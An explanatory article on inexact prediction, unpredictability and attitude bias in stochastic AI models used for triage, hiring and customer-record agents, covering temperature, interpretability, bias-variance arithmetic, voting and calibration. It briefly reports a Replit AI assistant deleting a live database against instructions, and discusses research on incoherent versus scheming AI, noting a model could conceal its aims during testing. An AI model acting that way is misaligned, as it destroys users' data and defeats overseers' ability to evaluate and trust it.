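# Inexact prediction, unpredictable behaviour and attitude bias in stochastic AI models used for high-stakes decisions

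## How a trained model produces its answer, and what high-stakes use asks of it

A stochastic AI model is a program that is learned from data and outputs a probability distribution or a random draw from one, so the same request can get different answers. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Hospitals, employers and companies with many customers use such models, along with older ones that sort cases into categories, for decisions that can do lasting harm when wrong.

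These models go wrong in roughly three ways. An *inexact prediction* is an output that differs from the correct answer, or a stated confidence that differs from the real chance of being right. Researchers write about it as error, hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or made up) and miscalibration. *Unpredictable behaviour* is variation in what a model does that its user cannot foresee, either across repeated runs or when the input changes in irrelevant ways. Researchers usually call it inconsistency or brittleness, and *StabilityBench* (2026), a test of how steady language models' answers are, also uses the term instability. *Attitude bias* is a systematic tilt, unwarranted by the relevant evidence, in how a model judges or treats people, groups or viewpoints. Most papers call it social bias or stereotyping.

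*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) traces both errors and inherited human prejudices to the way models learn, by fitting statistical patterns in examples. Some of the variation between answers comes instead from a random draw made after the model has finished its computation, so inexact prediction, unpredictable behaviour and attitude bias need not share a cause.

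### From a request to an answer

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide how soon a nurse should call each patient back. One patient writes "chest pain since this morning", and the hospital's software adds an instruction to answer with "urgent", "soon" or "routine".

The software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Each token then becomes a list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this list to a shared memory because each layer reads from it and adds to it without erasing what was there. Attention layers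 bring in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "pain" come to reflect the word "chest" before it. Other layers transform the numbers at each position.

The numbers that the model computes while producing its answer are its *activations*. They change with every message, whereas the model's parameters are numbers that were fixed in training. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters.

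From the final activations the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *temperature*, τ, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Whoever runs the model chooses this setting, which is not learned in training.

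Three candidates are enough to show the effect. Say the scores for "urgent", "soon" and "routine" are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. At a temperature of 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 62.99. Dividing each exponential by its sum gives the probabilities:

| Token | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
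|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| soon | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| routine | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The software now draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If a thousand patients sent the same message, about 90 of them would get "routine" at the higher temperature and about 16 at the lower one. The scores and their order are the same in both columns, but the temperature changes how often a low-ranked token is drawn. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "urgent" goes from about 7 times as likely as "routine" to about 55 times.

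At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). In principle, the same text then gives the same answer every time, but in practice answers can still vary because of how the hardware executes the arithmetic. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls this kind of variation non-deterministic but not stochastic, since the laws of probability need not describe it. A repeatable answer is also not necessarily a good one. If "routine" had the top score, the software would return it at temperature zero for every patient with this message.

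Operators have reasons to leave some randomness in. Jurafsky and Martin explain that greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Sampling from the unmodified distribution can produce strange sentences, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many that together they come up often enough to matter. A low temperature is a compromise between the two.

For a longer answer, the software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the computation again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. An explanation of 200 tokens takes 200 draws, each of which depends on the earlier ones. If the first draw happens to be "routine", the sentences that follow will probably justify "routine".

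A classifier, the older kind of model, can compute probabilities without then picking an outcome at random. Sabuncu (2020), in *Intelligence plays dice*, notes that most machine-learning models give a fixed output for a given input once training is over, which for a classifier can be a list of probabilities. For example, a model that estimates from a job application how likely the applicant is to pass an interview may compute 0.62 today, and it will compute 0.62 for the same application tomorrow. A threshold then turns this number into a decision. The employer invites the applicant if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.65. The model is the same in both cases, so a complaint about the decision may really be about the threshold. Sabuncu's definition of a stochastic computation requires a random component in the result, which would exclude this classifier. The broader usage includes it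 because its output is a probability distribution.

A language model can also work as a classifier. The hospital's software could read the model's probabilities for "urgent", "soon" and "routine" and apply a rule, such as sending any case with a probability above 0.2 for "urgent" to a nurse at once. That would remove the random draw from the decision but would not make the probabilities correct.

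### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes if one wrong output can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. Stadelmann and colleagues, who write mainly about military uses, similarly refer to irreversible decisions.

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* lists AI-assisted triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, among the recent applications of language models. In a hospital, wrongly classing a patient as routine can delay urgent care by hours. In hiring, an error can deny an applicant a job, and the applicant may never be able to trace the rejection to the software. The European Commission also warns that recruitment systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

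The third case is an agent (a language model that can operate other software) in charge of customer records. It may issue refunds, change bookings or cancel accounts, and its output takes effect without anyone reading it first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

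The legal category of high-risk uses is narrower. *Annex III* of the European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage and the filtering of job applications as high-risk, but has no general entry for agents that change customer records. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

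Developers usually report a model's quality as an average, such as the share of test questions it gets right. An average is a fair guide for someone who will use the model many times and can tolerate some errors, but a patient with chest pain gets one answer, and the average doesn't show whether that answer is right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Anthropic, 2022) describes how large models combine a predictable average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, with specific outputs that are hard to predict.

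An average does not show where a system's failures occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so their owners can work out beforehand which trips to avoid. The owners of two others cannot do this, because those systems fail in complicated patterns or in no pattern at all.

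Failures may also be concentrated in particular groups. A screening tool that is right about 95% of applicants could be right about everyone in the majority and wrong about half of a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. Its overall accuracy would be the same if the errors were spread evenly.

An average score also hides how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail score gives a badly formatted reply the same weight as a deleted file. They tested 15 models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose while reliability, which they measure separately, improved only a little. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable working on its own.

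Small error rates add up when one decision depends on many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a visual inspection model that is right about 95% of single images, in a factory where a large item may need 30 images. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Mistakes on images of the same object may well be correlated, which would lower the figure. Even so, accuracy per image is a poor guide to accuracy per item. The same caution applies to an agent that takes thirty steps to settle one complaint.

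### Looking inside the model

The nurse sees the same word, "routine", whether it was the model's top candidate or a draw that comes up one time in eleven. The token probabilities would show which it was, but not what in the message or the model produced the scores. Interpretability research tries to find that out by examining and altering the model's activations, mostly using a handful of tools.

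A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for many answers already marked right or wrong, train the probe on some of these activations and test it on the rest. Training the probe does not change the model.

If one layer holds 4,000 activations for a token, each state of that layer is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which the model represents a concept. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations for each of two classes of examples and subtract one average from the other. Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability* lists truth, sentiment and the refusal of requests among the concepts that researchers have isolated this way.

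Single activations are often hard to interpret, because a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the activations into a much larger set of features, with only a few active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from them. A feature is a property of the input, such as a token being part of a person's name, though *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls the notion fuzzy.

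In *ablation*, researchers remove a part or a direction from the computation to see what changes. The lecture slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) describe a model completing a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to "17…". The model gives "35" a probability of 0.40. When researchers set the output of one component to zero, the probability drops to 0.15, so that component contributes to the answer. In *steering*, researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as they expected, for example whether the model refuses more often.

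A *circuit* is a set of connected internal parts that researchers have shown to produce a particular output. Sawant and Krejčí describe one that continues repeated text. When a passage has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again, one part of the circuit locates the earlier "Aunt" and another copies the word that followed it, "Sally". To test a claim about a circuit, researchers propose what each part does, intervene on it, and revise the proposal if the model's output does not change as predicted.

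These tools give evidence of different strength. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. In the triage example, a probe might predict the patient's sex from the activations almost perfectly because the message mentions a husband, even though the score for "urgent" would have been the same whatever the patient's sex. The probe's success would not prove that the model discriminates by sex.

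To get causal evidence, the auditor would have to intervene by removing or reversing the direction for sex, leave the rest of the computation alone, and check whether the probability of "urgent" changes. Interventions can also mislead. Setting a component to zero may put the model in a state that no real input would cause, and the resulting damage may then reflect that unusual state more than the component's normal function. Researchers therefore often use a variant called activation patching, which replaces the component's activations with ones recorded from another real input.

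How much a user needs to know about how a model produces its answers depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to flag doubtful answers can use a signal that correlates with them, provided the correlation holds for new patients. The hospital needs to know what caused an answer if it wants to repair the model or explain to a patient why the model gave that answer.

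## Telling inexactness, unpredictability and attitude bias apart

The word "bias" here can mean attitude bias or *statistical bias*, the gap between a model's average output and the correct one. A hospital model that scores every patient's urgency ten points too low has a statistical bias but no attitude bias. If the model instead scores men five points too high and women five points too low, it has an attitude bias, but its statistical bias over a ward with equal numbers of men and women is zero.

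A simpler version of the triage example makes all three failures precise. Suppose the model only has to output "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a patient is urgent, and let p be the probability of "yes" for a given message. For a patient who really is urgent:

- The model is inexact if p is below 1. Miscalibrated confidence is inexact too, even if the answer happens to be correct.
- Its behaviour is unpredictable if p lies between 0 and 1, so that repeated runs give different answers, or if p changes when someone rewords the message without changing its meaning.
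- It has an attitude bias if p changes with a group label that has no bearing on urgency. (For some conditions age or sex does have a bearing, and a difference may then be warranted.)

Each failure can occur without the other two. A model that outputs "no" for every urgent patient, in every run and whatever the group label, is inexact but shows neither unpredictability nor attitude bias. Unpredictability and attitude bias can occur alone only if a question has more than one acceptable answer. When there is one right answer, a model whose answers vary must be wrong some of the time. But if two o'clock and three o'clock are equally good times for a nurse to call a patient, a model that picks a different one of these times in each run is unpredictable without being wrong.

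Similarly, when the right answer is the same for both groups, a model that gives them different answers is wrong about at least one. But suppose an employer has to choose between a man and a woman who are equally good for the job, and the model always recommends the man. Neither choice would be a mistake, and the recommendation never varies, yet over many such pairs the model is clearly biased against women.

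Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues specify a measure along these lines for clinical agents in *Instability Floors* (2026). It counts how often an agent's action changes when the patient's group label changes, but only in cases where clinicians would accept both actions. This separates sensitivity to the label from medical error. They have not used the measure yet because the clinical review of which actions are acceptable is incomplete.

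### Splitting error into bias and variance

The bias-variance decomposition separates steady errors from erratic ones. To apply it to triage, count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correct output for an urgent patient is 1, so the squared error is 0 when the model outputs "yes" and 1 when it outputs "no". Averaged over many runs, this gives

error = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

The model's average output is p, which falls short of the correct output by 1 − p. That shortfall is the statistical bias, and its square is

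bias² = (1 − p)²

*Variance* is the average squared distance between single outputs and their own average:

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The two parts add up to the whole error, since (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p.

For example, among three urgent patients, a model might never flag the one with sudden confusion as urgent, flag the one with abdominal pain half the time, and usually flag the one with chest pain.

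| Patient | p | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden confusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Abdominal pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 1.26 | 0.34 |

Variance makes up 0.34 of 1.6, or about 21% of the error, but the share varies widely between patients. For a single patient it is p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which equals p, so the more often the model is right about a patient, the larger the share of its remaining error that counts as variance. The share is 0% for the patient with confusion, 50% for the one with abdominal pain and 90% for the one with chest pain.

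Statisticians originally used the decomposition to study what happens when they retrain a model on different data, whereas here the model is fixed and only its runs differ. Domingos splits the error another way in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, comparing the correct answer with the model's most frequent answer instead of its average. Suppose p is 0.4 for an urgent patient. The most frequent answer is "no", which is wrong, so the bias is 1. The model gives the other answer, which is correct, in 40% of runs, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For yes/no questions, variance in Domingos's sense adds to the error where the model's usual answer is right and subtracts from it where the usual answer is wrong, which helps explain why a more consistent model can be a worse one.

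### One case under two group labels

Suppose an auditor sends the model an urgent message twice, changing only a label that places the patient in group A or group B. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The model would miss 10 in 100 such patients from group A and 30 in 100 from group B.

If the auditor runs each version once, both answers are "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and both are "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so 66% of such audits would find no difference. In 27%, the model would answer "yes" only for the patient from group A. In the other 7%, it would answer "yes" only for the patient from group B, which would make the tilt appear reversed.

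Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes with the label. Here it is 27% + 7% = 34%. Some of these flips would occur even if the label stayed the same, because the model's answers also vary between runs. Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for group A and 0.42 for group B. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that for a yes/no action the expected flip rate is the average of these two probabilities plus the square of the gap. Here that is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34, so a gap of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points to the flip rate.

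An auditor can easily miss an effect that small. An auditor who measured self-disagreement on group B alone would get 42%, notice that the flip rate is lower, and might conclude that the label makes no difference. Estimating the gap for one patient requires repeated runs under both labels, but one run per label can be enough to find a pattern across many patients if the auditor counts the flips in each direction. In a hundred cases like this one, about 27 flips would go against group B and 7 against group A. This count can still miss label effects that favour group A for some kinds of patient and group B for others.

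### What a majority vote does

An operator can also run the model five times on each message and take the majority answer. The probability of at least three "yes" answers is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

provided that the runs are independent. The table compares a single run with the vote.

| p, one run | p, majority of five | Variance, one run | Variance, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
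| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.240 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.210 | 0.136 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.090 | 0.008 |

Voting never increases the variance, but it reduces error only where the model is right more than half the time. At p = 0.4, the model becomes slightly more consistent, but its error rises from 60% to 68%. At p = 0.5, voting over any odd number of runs (odd to avoid ties) changes nothing.

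Voting narrows the gap between the two groups only from 20 points to about 15, and it makes the relative gap much larger. Without voting, the model missed three times as many patients from group B as from group A, and with voting it misses about 19 times as many. If the probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.4, voting would have widened the gap from 20 points to 37.

Measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that voting over five runs removed 39% of the self-disagreement of their main clinical model. Most of the model's decisions never varied, and many of those that did were close to an even split, where voting helps least.

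The best evidence on group differences comes from elections. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models profiles of real American voters and asked them to predict each person's vote. In all three elections studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted too few Democratic votes among men, by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and too many among women. Its predicted gap between the sexes was about three times the real one. Using the majority prediction from five runs instead of a single run brought no statistically detectable improvement for the racial group whose vote share each model predicted least accurately. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so taking a majority could remove hardly any variance.

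Polling several different models is not a sure remedy either, since models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on a typical question, 87% of the models that got it wrong had picked the same wrong option. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if some circumstances push every voter below an even chance of being right, the majority will be wrong in those circumstances no matter how many voters there are. Even moderate correlation makes extra voters nearly useless, since at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as noisy as that of ten independent ones.

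Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, point out that agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether the most common answer is right. High agreement can guarantee correctness only if the model's wrong answers are spread over several options. A yes/no decision has only one wrong answer, so agreement cannot guarantee correctness there. They also trained a model on its own majority answers to questions about charts, and its accuracy fell in all five attempts.

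### Are the errors of language models mostly variance?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. If the theory holds for AI, a very capable system might be more likely to cause harm through erratic mistakes than by single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of this in the errors of existing models. It defined *error-incoherence* as the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. Error-incoherence is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error comes from variance. In the example with three patients, it is 0.21.

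They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all available in the summer of 2025. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about the model's own attitudes to topics such as being switched off. For the multiple-choice science and knowledge questions they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to irrelevant input as well as the random draw. Their main measure for multiple choice uses a different error formula from the triage example, based on logarithms of probabilities. For software repairs they used the triage formula, with each automated test in place of a patient.

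The clearest result is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This result isn't trivial, because a model could fail a harder task in the same way every time, as in the case of the patient with sudden confusion, and error-incoherence would then fall. One reader had objected online that longer tasks are harder, so models naturally make more mistakes on them, but more mistakes don't have to mean more variance.

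Difficulty is still a possible confounder, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. This controls for question difficulty but does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may allow long arguments for several answers but short arguments for only one or two. When the researchers increased the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

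Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. In these models, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

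They also combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini by averaging the probabilities it gave to each option. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. Majority voting, by contrast, can push a decision further towards the wrong answer. But averaging produces a probability, so the hospital still needs a rule for turning it into a decision.

The main published criticism, the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent although it rarely makes a mistake, and a rock would count as coherent. The yes/no formula confirms the first point, since a model that recognises an urgent patient 99.9% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.999 on that patient. The post also argues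 that the paper's abstract overemphasised cases where larger models were more incoherent, when most experiments showed no change or the opposite.

One of the researchers replied that the name had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The term is "incoherence" in the abstract on the ICLR website and "error-incoherence" in a later version of the paper. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent".

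They also suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The experiments are weak evidence for this. Error-incoherence describes only what errors consist of, and a small share of consistent errors could still include the most harmful ones. The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers believe the training goals for them were not badly specified. They expect consistent error to come to dominate where training goals are badly specified, so their tasks leave out one of the main ways a system could acquire a wrong goal. The forum post adds that a model that concealed its aims during testing would look harmless in such measurements.

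A commenter who defended the study argued that a capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail consistently, so highly variable failures are evidence against that scenario. The argument is reasonable but applies only to the behaviour that researchers have measured. The same commenter said that, read fairly, the results are "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

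Other studies of long tasks have found both erratic and recurring failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts agents' tasks into those a model always completes, those it always fails and those with mixed results. On the mixed tasks, capable models gradually drifted from the sequence of tools that successful runs shared. But in *Memphis* (2026), a simulation based on a real attempt by an AI agent, the same failures recurred. An agent called Sol used improvised stands for its lights in 14 of 16 trials in one simulator, and it repeated particular mistakes in a second simulator with different code. Long tasks don't always make failures erratic, so an operator would have to repeat the task in question to find out whether they are.

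### Three hard cases

The definitions should also work in extreme cases. A model that outputs "no" for every urgent patient has an error of 1, a variance of 0 and an error-incoherence of 0, and a majority vote doesn't change its answers. Its behaviour is predictable because its output never varies, although a hospital that hasn't noticed the problem will be surprised by the first missed patient. Once the hospital knows about the error, it can foresee every instance. If the model also outputs "yes" for every patient who isn't urgent, the hospital can reverse the answers and get perfect triage.

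A model can also be consistently wrong about one group. When Qi and colleagues told Claude only a voter's gender, race or level of education, it stereotyped with no variance, assigning every member of a given group to the same candidate in all 20 repetitions.

Suppose the hospital replaces its model with a fair coin. The coin has p = 0.5 for every patient, so it has no attitude bias, but it is useless for triage. For an urgent patient its error is 0.5, half from bias and half from variance. The bias arises because the coin's average output is halfway between "no" and the correct answer, "yes". Its error-incoherence is therefore only 0.5, even though its output is as random as a yes-or-no answer can be. The model with p = 0.9 for the patient with chest pain is less random than the coin but has a higher error-incoherence, so error-incoherence is a poor measure of how random a model is.

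However, tossing a coin is a good way to choose between two equally urgent patients when only one nurse is free. Either choice is acceptable, and a fixed rule such as alphabetical order would favour the same people every time. Another commenter on the forum post made the related point that, in games where the best strategy is to randomise, a perfect player would seem incoherent by this measure.

Some questions have no single right answer because the outcome is uncertain. If 60 of 100 patients who send identical messages turn out to be urgent cases, the best fixed answer to "Is this urgent?" is "yes" (assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad), and it will be wrong 40 times. Domingos treats this unavoidable error as noise, separate from bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues assume this noise is zero, which is reasonable for exam questions but often not for medicine.

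Other questions, such as how to word bad news, are matters of judgement with no single correct answer. Statistical bias cannot be measured for these questions, and inexactness can only be judged against a range of acceptable answers. Unpredictability can still be measured. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and reported only how much the answers varied.

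An auditor can also look for attitude bias by comparing groups, which does not require knowing the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex. They compared versions that shared the same seed, the number that starts the random draw. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences between groups was statistically significant. In an earlier test of four models, though, they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Differences between configurations were far larger. The share of responses that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the configuration, and comparing groups cannot show which of those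 rates is right.

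## Inexact prediction: why a well-trained model still gets cases wrong

A model can score well on every test its developers ran and still give the wrong answer for the next patient. Sometimes the patient's message doesn't contain enough information for anyone to predict the outcome. In other cases, the training data had a gap or a mistake, the patients who now write in differ from those in the data, or training rewarded guessing over answering "I don't know".

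### Outcomes the input does not determine

Two patients who both write "chest pain since this morning" may need different care, so a model that sees only those words will unavoidably make some errors, which Domingos calls noise. A blood test would reduce this error by adding information to the input, but a larger model or more training data wouldn't.

Ambiguous questions cause similar errors. For example, a user may ask about phones and mean landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this example but leaves such errors out of its theory because nobody can judge them from the question and answer alone.

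In these cases the best possible output is an accurate probability. If 30% of the patients who send this message need urgent care, the right output is 0.3, although each patient either needs urgent care or doesn't.

### Calibration and two ways to score it

*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often predictions are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time.

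The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures departures from this. An auditor sorts the cases into groups with similar stated probabilities. In each group the auditor takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the event happened, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |average probability − observed share|

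The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both measures.

Take ten patients, five of whom are urgent, and three models that each output a probability of urgency:

| Patients | Urgent? | Constant model | Graded model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
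| 5 | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 7 to 10 | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The graded model outputs 0.8 for five patients, of whom four are urgent, and 0.2 for the other five, of whom one is urgent. Both gaps are zero, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. The certain model outputs 0 for six patients, one of whom is urgent. The gap for this group is 1/6 and the group makes up 6/10 of the cases, so the model's ECE is 0.10.

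| | Constant | Graded | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (0.5 or more counts as "urgent") | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated but useless for single cases, since a nurse can't use it to decide whom to call first. The certain model is the most accurate of the three and has the best Brier score, but it is overconfident and gives patient 5, who is urgent, a probability of zero. A nurse who double-checks only the doubtful cases would not check this patient, because the model marks no case as doubtful.

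Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real audit. Even if 0.8 is the right probability for each of five patients, the chance that exactly four of them are urgent is only 41%. Most samples of this size would therefore show a calibration error even if the model is well calibrated. The ECE also depends on how the auditor groups the cases.

### Gaps and faults in the training data

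Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem of sparse data with a curve fitted to eleven points from a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are accurate and close together. Small measurement errors shift it slightly away from the parabola. It departs much further in a wide gap between two points, where a more flexible model, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly. The fitted curve still gives a value everywhere in the gap, and nothing about that value shows that it is poorly supported.

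In triage, the gap in the training data might be a rare disease, or a common one in a patient with an unusual history. Such patients are also rare in the test data, so errors on them hardly lower the average score. The model's confidence is a poor warning of these errors too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that miscalibration is particularly severe on rare questions and on inputs unlike the training data.

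Training data can also be wrong. Language models reproduce factual errors from their training text, though Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training reduce some of these, such as common misconceptions. Wrong labels are harder to notice. If a hospital's old records label a certain kind of heart attack as routine, a model trained on them will learn the mistake, and a test set taken from the same records will count it as correct.

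Correct training data can go out of date. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that deployed models generally do not keep learning. If the recommended dose of a drug changes after training, the model will keep recommending the old dose unless someone retrains it or puts the new guideline into its input.

A well-trained model can also get cases wrong because they differ from those it was trained on. A hospital might train a model on messages from adults and then open the service to parents writing about infants. Developers estimate accuracy on data held back from the training set, so the estimate applies to new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Accuracy on the parents' messages may therefore be lower than the published figure.

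Causes like these affect many cases at once, which changes the result in the factory example. There, a model that is right on 95% of single images had a 78.5% chance of at least one error in 30, assuming independent errors. But if an item has an unfamiliar finish, all 30 of its images differ from the training data. Suppose the error rate per image is 1% for nine items in ten and 41% for the tenth, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance of at least one error is then 26% for an ordinary item and almost 100% for an unusual one, or 33% overall. If the model always got either all of an item's images wrong or none of them, the chance would be 5%.

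Errors could also affect more items than they would if they were independent. The average is 1.5 wrong images per item however the errors are distributed, and if they were spread as evenly as possible, every item would have one or two. A factory can measure the share of items with an error by running the model on a few hundred of them. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that one should expect a wrong overall prediction every time the system is used, which is too strong even if that share is 78.5%. Their conclusion also assumes that one wrong image makes the overall prediction wrong, which depends on how the factory combines the results for each image.

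### Why training can reward a guess

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain these errors in terms of both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

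The argument about pretraining starts from an ideal case in which the training text contains no errors. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Any language model can then double as a checker, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Test this checker on a mixture of half valid statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half errors picked at random. The main theorem is

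err ≥ 2 × err_check − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_check is the share of test statements that the checker misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to the statements its checker accepts with how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the checker can fail:

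- It may accept an error. The model then generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, whereas the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_check.
- It may reject a valid statement, which means the model gives too little probability to something that occurs in real text. If δ is small, the model's total probability for rejected statements must still be about right, so most of what is missing from the valid ones has to go to errors. The term |V|/|E| allows for the little that valid statements still receive.

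The next premise is that pretraining makes δ small. If δ were not zero, one could reduce the training loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a suitable constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

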